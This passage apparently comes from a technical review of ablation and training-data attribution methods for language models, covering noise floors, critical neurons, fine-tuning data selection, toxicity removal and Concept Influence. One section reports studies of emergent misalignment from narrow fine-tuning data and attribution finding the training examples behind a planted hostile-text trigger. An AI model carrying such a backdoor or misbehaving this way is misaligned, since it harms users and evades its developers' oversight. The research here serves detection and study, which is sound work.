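His results do not distinguish this explanation from real interactions. He gives the size of the effect of the meaningless change but not its sign, which would show whether the errors tend in one direction. He also doesn't make clear how he obtained the single-neuron figures. He describes ablations, but elsewhere says that he used attribution patching for neurons and that it failed a check against true ablation. If the figures are gradient estimates, the error from the straight-line approximation could also give the sum the wrong sign. Repeating the measurement with 32-bit numbers and real ablations would resolve most of these uncertainties.

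The evidence for the floor is stronger than the evidence for the cancellation. A shared error shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking, so it cannot explain why the rankings from the two halves disagreed. But the floor is specific to this model, number format and amount of data, and a more precise measurement could lower it.

### Which tokens to score

Mishra's second warning is that ablating each part of a model and measuring the loss on the final answer can fail to show which parts matter for reasoning. The written reasoning usually states the answer before the model gives it formally, so the model only has to copy it. In the four models he tested, the average loss on the answer was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, and removing a single attention head usually barely changed it. In the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one head out of 336 received 97% of the total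 importance.

Mishra then used the scores to decide which heads to delete. He removed 40 of the 336 heads from the DeepSeek model and 44 from a Qwen model of the same size, and tested both on school mathematics problems. When he chose the heads by their effect on the answer instead of the reasoning, accuracy was 27.6 percentage points lower for DeepSeek and 32.2 points lower for Qwen. This held in all five repetitions for both models. For two models with 7 billion parameters, the differences were −1.1 and 20.5 points, but results varied too much across three repetitions for either to be reliable.

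As a control, Mishra scored the answer with the reasoning removed from the prompt, which made the answer hard to predict again. Choosing heads by this measure did about as badly, with losses of 27.6 and 35.9 points, so the nearly perfect prediction of the answer is not the whole explanation. A head's effect on the scored tokens can therefore be clear and still be a poor guide to what the model needs in order to reason.

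Perplexity also measured the damage poorly. In both 7-billion-parameter models, choosing heads using the answer gave a slightly lower loss on the reasoning text, even in the model where accuracy appeared to be 20.5 points worse.

### Critical neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict Mishra. They found that removing 3 to 45 neurons could ruin each of 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their method adds noise to the input 100 times and ranks the neurons by how much their activations change. It then sets neurons to zero one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, until perplexity has risen at least tenfold. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, removing three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to 22,400, and accuracy fell to zero on seven benchmarks. In the DeepSeek model that Mishra studied, removing 23 neurons raised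 perplexity from 61 to 1,280.

Qin and colleagues repeated the test on three smaller models with 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers and got almost identical results, so rounding does not explain this effect.

Both findings can be true because they describe different parts of the same distribution. Mishra's median and rank correlations depend mainly on typical neurons, so a handful of extreme ones would hardly affect them. If 23 of the 250,880 neurons were critical, fifty random groups of 100 would probably miss all of them, since the groups would cover only 2% of the neurons. Another of Mishra's tests suggests that the extremes are real and shows that his ranking is not pure noise. Removing the top 1% of neurons in the ranking raised the loss by 0.70, whereas removing random sets of up to 10% raised it by at most 0.085.

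The critical neurons can also look harmless one at a time. Qin and colleagues removed every combination of the four they had found in a Llama model with one billion parameters:

| Neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,590,000 |

Any one of the four is enough to keep the model working, so Shapley values would divide the credit among them here too.

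However, the two studies count different units. Mishra's neurons are the activations that enter an MLP block's last layer, while most of Qin and colleagues' critical neurons are in that layer itself. Qin and colleagues' figures imply about 109 million neurons for the model in which Mishra counts 250,880. The 23 critical neurons may therefore not be among the units that Mishra scored, and neither study shows what would happen if they were.

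The collapse is also hard to interpret. A Llama model that gave equal probability to each of its roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged model's perplexity is 1,590,000, so it is confidently predicting the wrong tokens, which a loss of information alone would not explain. This suggests spoofing by the zeros, as in the reward models. Qin and colleagues argue that the neurons are not mere outliers in scale because the results agree across number formats. That agreement rules out only rounding and overflow, since neurons with unusually large activations would give the same result in every format. Setting the neurons to their average values would show how much of the damage comes from the zeros.

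### Checking an ablation claim

Small effects and large effects mislead for different reasons, so they need different checks. Before claiming that a unit does not matter, a researcher can do the following:

- Look at the intact loss on the scored tokens. If it is already close to zero, she should score other tokens, and for a reasoning model these should include the reasoning.
- Repeat the run with many meaningless changes the size of a rounding error, and record the average and spread of their effects with the sign. If the average is −0.00003 and the spread 0.0001, she should subtract the average from every result and ignore effects of less than about 0.0002.
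- Compare the drop in the logit with the unit's direct effect. If the drop is much smaller, she can ablate the unit again while holding the normalisation factor at its original value, and then while holding later components at their original outputs. The differences show how much of the repair came from each.
- Remove the unit together with its likely backups. Conditional co-ablation can suggest candidates, but she should add units that worked against the output in the intact model, because it tends to miss them.

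A claim that a unit is critical needs other evidence. The researcher should repeat the ablation with at least one other replacement value, and if the inputs come in pairs, she can convert each value into a dose. An effect that appears only at a dose of −10 is weak evidence about normal operation. She should also compare the unit with many random units. In a preliminary test, Mishra removed a single attention head from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and accuracy fell from 68.8% to 1.4%. But he tested only three random heads for comparison, and removing one of them lowered accuracy by 45 points. He draws no conclusion from the test.

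Finally, a researcher should read what the damaged model writes. After Qin and colleagues ablated neurons in Llama and DeepSeek models with 70 billion parameters, the models answered every sample question, including "What is 2 + 2?", with a row of backslashes. If such a model scores zero on a mathematics benchmark, the score is not evidence that the ablated neurons had anything to do with mathematics.

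## Acting on the scores

Researchers use scores for hidden units mostly for pruning, as when Mishra deleted attention heads. Scores for training examples have more uses. A developer can use them to correct labels, choose what to train on next or remove the data behind a behaviour. Each of these tasks can also be done with less computation, for example by sorting by loss, comparing embeddings or drawing a random sample, so influence scores are worth computing only if they give better results.

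### Finding mislabelled examples

A developer who suspects that some of her 10,000 labels are wrong may have time to check only a few hundred. If she has a separate set of examples with trusted labels, she can start with the training examples that most harm predictions on that set. Otherwise, she can start with the examples that have the highest self-influence, which is an example's influence on its own loss. Garima and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 examples this way. Mislabeled examples score highly because the other examples do not support their labels.

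Sorting the examples by loss takes less computation. Suppose the true values in the three-point regression lie on y = x, but someone mislabelled the third point by entering 6 instead of 3.

| Point | Loss | Self-influence | Loss after training without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| (2, 2) | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| (3, 6) | 0.57 | 0.74 | 4.50 |

If the developer sorts by loss, she will check (2, 2) first, but its label is correct. The wrong label has pulled the line towards its own point, which lowers that point's loss and raises its neighbour's. Sorting by self-influence finds the error. Sorting by the last column also finds it, by a wider margin and without gradients or a Hessian. For a large dataset, she can split the data into ten parts, train ten models that each leave out one part, and record each example's loss under the model that wasn't trained on it.

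A convincing test of influence scores should include this ten-model ranking and check the same number of labels for each method. Most tests compare against random order, which is easy to beat, and TracIn beat it in Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. The wrong labels in such tests are also often assigned at random, whereas human annotators tend to make mistakes on ambiguous pictures, and those mistakes may be harder to tell from unusual but correctly labeled examples.

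The last step is to correct the labels, retrain and measure accuracy on trusted examples. Deleting every example with a high score is risky, because rare but correct examples also score highly. Feldman and Zhang's experiments with removing examples from ImageNet suggest that such rare examples can be useful.

### Choosing fine-tuning data

Developers fine-tune language models on requests paired with good answers, often selected from a much larger pool. To prepare a model for a particular task, they can use a small set of task examples as queries and look for the candidates in the pool that would help most. LESS (Xia et al., 2024) does this with a variant of TracIn. The developer first trains small LoRA matrices on part of the pool and saves several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, she computes the gradient for every query and the update that the Adam optimiser would make for every candidate,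 then compresses both by random projection. A candidate's score for a query is the cosine similarity between the compressed update and the compressed gradient, averaged over the checkpoints.

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared LESS with methods that need less computation. One of these, RDS+, takes a weighted average of the model's hidden states over each text and selects the candidates most similar to the queries. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 selected examples for each of seven tasks. The table shows average scores for two pool sizes.

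| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Embeddings from a small separate model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

They did not run LESS on the larger pool because it would have needed three gradient computations for each of the 5.8 million examples.

Most of the gap between LESS and RDS+ comes from a single coding test, where LESS scored 19.6 and RDS+ scored 31.8. On the other six tasks, their averages were 48.4 and 48.9. These are single runs, so RDS+ may not select better data in general. It is much clearer that RDS+ takes less computation. Ivison and colleagues count 2 operations per parameter and token for a forward pass and 6 for a training step. If each gradient counts as a training step, scoring the pool of 200,000 examples with LESS takes 1.5 times as much computation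 as training on the whole pool for two passes. Scoring it with RDS+ takes as much as training on about 33,000 examples for two passes. Both methods can reuse their stored numbers for further tasks, which reduces the computation per task.

A random sample should therefore be larger than the selected one, by as many examples as the model could train on with the saved computation. By this standard, Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ beat random selection by an average of two points, but only when they selected hundreds of thousands of examples or more.

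Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores contain useful information in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They sorted a pool of training examples into ten groups by distance from the queries, then trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. With LESS, closer groups consistently gave a lower loss on the queries. With RDS+ and embeddings, the relationship was weak, and sometimes the most distant group gave the lowest loss.

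However, a lower loss did not reliably mean better answers. In the closest group, embeddings led to better task performance than LESS on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss. When Nayak and colleagues selected between 500 and 10,000 examples, LESS did best on three of the five tasks, but its advantage shrank as they selected more. With a different pool of examples, RDS+ and embeddings matched or beat LESS. In some settings, no method improved on the model without fine-tuning, so a convincing comparison should also include that model.

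LESS therefore predicts the loss it was designed to predict, but a developer who cares about task performance and has to pay for data selection has better reason to start with RDS+.

### Removing the data behind unwanted behaviour

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coalson and others tried to make a language model with 160 million parameters less toxic. They used EK-FAC to rank the pretraining documents by their influence on toxic output. Leaving out the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Leaving out half reduced it by 33%, but perplexity rose by 21%.

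Whole documents were too large a unit to score, because high scores came partly from common function words and from odd tokens in harmless text. The researchers then scored single tokens, subtracted the influence on non-toxic output and penalised about 2% of the tokens during pretraining. This cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level in models with up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. Matlin and colleagues point out that a simple classifier of toxic tokens might do as well if the comparison includes the computation needed for EK-FAC.

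A removal experiment therefore needs two comparisons, one that removes an equal amount of data at random and one that removes the data an ordinary classifier would choose. It should also measure what else the model lost.

### Concept Influence

A behaviour such as flattery can take many forms, but an ordinary influence query uses only one text. The highest-scoring training examples may therefore share that text's vocabulary but have little to do with the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss on the text with the activation of a concept inside the model.

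The concept is a direction v in the activations of one layer. It can come from a linear probe, a weighting of the activations that separates texts with a trait from texts without it. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret. If a(x) is the list of activations on a test input x, the product v · a(x) measures how strongly the concept is present. A training example z then has the score

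−∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

This is the influence formula with the concept in place of the query's loss. The minus sign, which the paper leaves out, makes the score positive for examples that strengthen the concept. The method still needs test inputs. Kowal and colleagues use the fine-tuned model's responses that show the trait most strongly.

They derive faster versions in three steps:

1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, and do the same for the matrix that links a change in activations on z to a change on x. The score becomes −v · ∇ₐℓ(z), which measures how far training on z pushes that layer's activations along v.
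2. Replace this push with the difference between the activations on the training response and on the model's own response to the same prompt. The result is Projection Difference, a method from earlier work on persona vectors.
3. Drop the model's own response, which leaves v · a(z). This is the Vector Filter.

Suppose the training response to one prompt has a concept activation of 3 and the model's own response has 2.5, while for a second prompt the activations are 2 and 0. The Vector Filter ranks the first example higher (3 against 2). Projection Difference ranks the second higher (2 against 0.5), because the model already answers the first prompt in nearly the same way. Neither version computes what would happen without the example, and the second step assumes a rough proportionality, so both versions need experiments to justify them.

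Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave more widely. The datasets contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty arithmetic, and half of each dataset was harmless. Another language model rated how "evil" the responses were, from 0 to 100. The researchers then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples and retrained.

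Concept Influence beat standard influence functions with EK-FAC on all four datasets. The faster versions also beat influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as the opinion and medical advice data did. On the arithmetic data, which has little in common with the "evil" test questions, Projection Difference became less reliable than influence functions and the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. This distribution shift limits the faster versions, which matters because developers most need attribution when the harmful data does not look harmful.

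The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples. The two gradient methods also need the inverse Hessian, and the table excludes the time taken to compute it.

| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1 |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2 |
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4 |

Kowal and colleagues state in their summary that both approximations are more than 20 times faster than influence functions, but only the Vector Filter is that fast. At these rates, a million examples would take 13 days with influence functions and 16 hours with the Vector Filter.

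In one result, the full insecure-code dataset produced an "evil" score of about 1, while an influential subset containing 10% to 20% of it produced a score of about 10. Part of this increase may come from leaving out the harmless half of the dataset. Testing a random sample of the same size from the insecure half would show whether the influence scores do more than separate insecure code from harmless code.

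Kowal and colleagues also filtered OASST1, a public collection of conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same ability score and an "evil" score of 0.8. A small dataset may be enough to teach the format of a conversation, and it contains fewer toxic examples, so the filter should again be compared with a random 5%, and also with a toxicity classifier.

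The method may be most useful when nobody knows what to look for. In a small test, Kowal and colleagues trained a model with 33 million parameters to produce hostile text after a trigger. They compared the model's features before and after this training, then ranked the training data by its influence on the new features. They found the trigger examples with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.95 (1 is perfect), without using any information about the trigger.

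### Mechanistic Data Attribution

Concept Influence traces a direction in a layer's activations. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trace a single component, such as a neuron or an attention head, to the examples that helped to form it. Their score for a training example z is

−∇ℓ(z; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(θ)

where the gradients and the Hessian cover only the component's own parameters, and f measures how well the component does its job. A positive score means that training on z strengthens the component.

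Chen and colleagues' main example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head raises the probability of "B". To measure this, they give the model repeated blocks of random tokens and let f be the amount that the head adds directly to the logits of the correct next tokens. This amount excludes effects that reach the head through earlier components.

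They trained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and scored every training example from the period in which an induction head formed. For the smallest model, this meant 1,024,000 examples over 1,000 steps. They then repeated the training, either ignoring the gradients of the highest-scoring examples or inserting extra copies of them. In most cases they changed about 10% of the scored examples, which was 100,000 for the smallest model.

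Removing the examples delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Doing the same with an equal number of random examples had little effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

The high-scoring examples were full of repetition and included XML files, LaTeX, code and even meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". To test whether a search for repeated phrases would have found equally good examples, Chen and colleagues used a stricter control that contained the same repeated two- and three-token sequences and matched the selected data in entropy and subject area. The examples chosen by influence still had the strongest effect. This control is much more informative than random data, and claims about the origin of other components need a similar control.

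They also checked the result by ablation, setting the head's output to zero on a copying task and measuring how far the correct token's logit fell. Ranking the training runs by this drop gave the same order as ranking them by the head's attention pattern, so the data had changed what the head contributed to the output as well as where it attended.

The selected examples affect when the head forms more than whether it forms. With or without them, the head eventually reached a similar strength, and it kept developing even when training ignored a random 95% of the examples for a time. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the selected examples necessary for the head. In the largest model, weakening some heads also strengthened others, so removing data to prevent a mechanism may only move it elsewhere.

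They gave the top 2,000 examples for the smallest model to another language model, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate similar text. Adding this text during training raised the head score (the average attention paid to the correct earlier token) in all four models.

| Model | Synthetic examples added | Head score without them | Head score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
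| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Patterns from the largest model's own scores raised its result only to 0.521, so the smallest model's scores were more useful. They also took less computation, at 11.6 processor-hours compared with 47.3 for the largest model's. But researchers already knew that induction heads copy repeated sequences, and a programmer could write repetitive text without computing attribution scores. The synthetic data would have to improve results more than such text does to show that the scores were worth computing.

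The same interventions changed in-context learning, the model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. It improved when the induction head formed sooner and worsened when the head formed later. Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but accept that hidden confounders are possible. Repetitive data could speed up the head's formation and separately improve in-context learning. Ablating the head in the models trained on extra copies would help settle this, because the improvement should mostly disappear if it depends on the head.

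### Judging attribution by pretraining decisions

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should be judged by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. They want researchers to find a property that influential documents share, turn it into a rule for selecting new data, and test the rule on a corpus they did not use to find the property. Ranking old documents is not enough, because data that helped a model learn an ability may add nothing once the model has learned it. For example, in a regression trained to its minimum, adding more copies of the same three points would not change θ.

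They also separate claims that researchers often treat as one. Evidence that certain documents contributed to an ability does not show why they did, and a successful change to the data does not prove the explanation behind it. The induction-head experiments show that changing the data works and provide some evidence about why, but they do not show that the resulting rule is better than one that takes less compute.

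The proposed test compares the new rule with selection by perplexity, by quality classifiers and by embeddings. Every method gets the same total computation, including the computation used to discover the rule, and methods that need less use the remainder for more training or for tuning the data mixture. Each method needs at least three training runs. The new rule must improve the target ability without lowering other accuracies by more than about half a percentage point. If it fails for two different abilities, Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted at that scale.

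Many selection studies compare equal numbers of examples and ignore the computation spent on choosing them. Counting that computation would correct their main weakness, and it would also make the test very demanding. The illustration uses a model with up to a billion parameters, 10 billion tokens and ten checkpoints. Computing gradients for all the tokens at every checkpoint would take about as much computation as training that model ten times, so a model using a selection method that needs less computation could train on roughly 100 billion extra tokens.

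Counting all of this computation against one training run seems unfair, because the rule's main attraction is that developers can reuse it. If discovering the rule takes as much computation as ten runs and the rule then guides 100 runs of the same size, discovery adds only 10% to the computation for each run. A fairer test would measure how many runs must use the rule before it saves as much computation as its discovery took.

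Matlin and colleagues report no experiments of their own, so we don't know whether any rule would pass. People also compute influence for reasons other than choosing pretraining data. A publisher that wants to know whether its books shaped an answer, or a developer investigating a backdoor, needs an accurate account of one existing model. A method could give that account and still be worse than a perplexity filter at choosing the next model's data.
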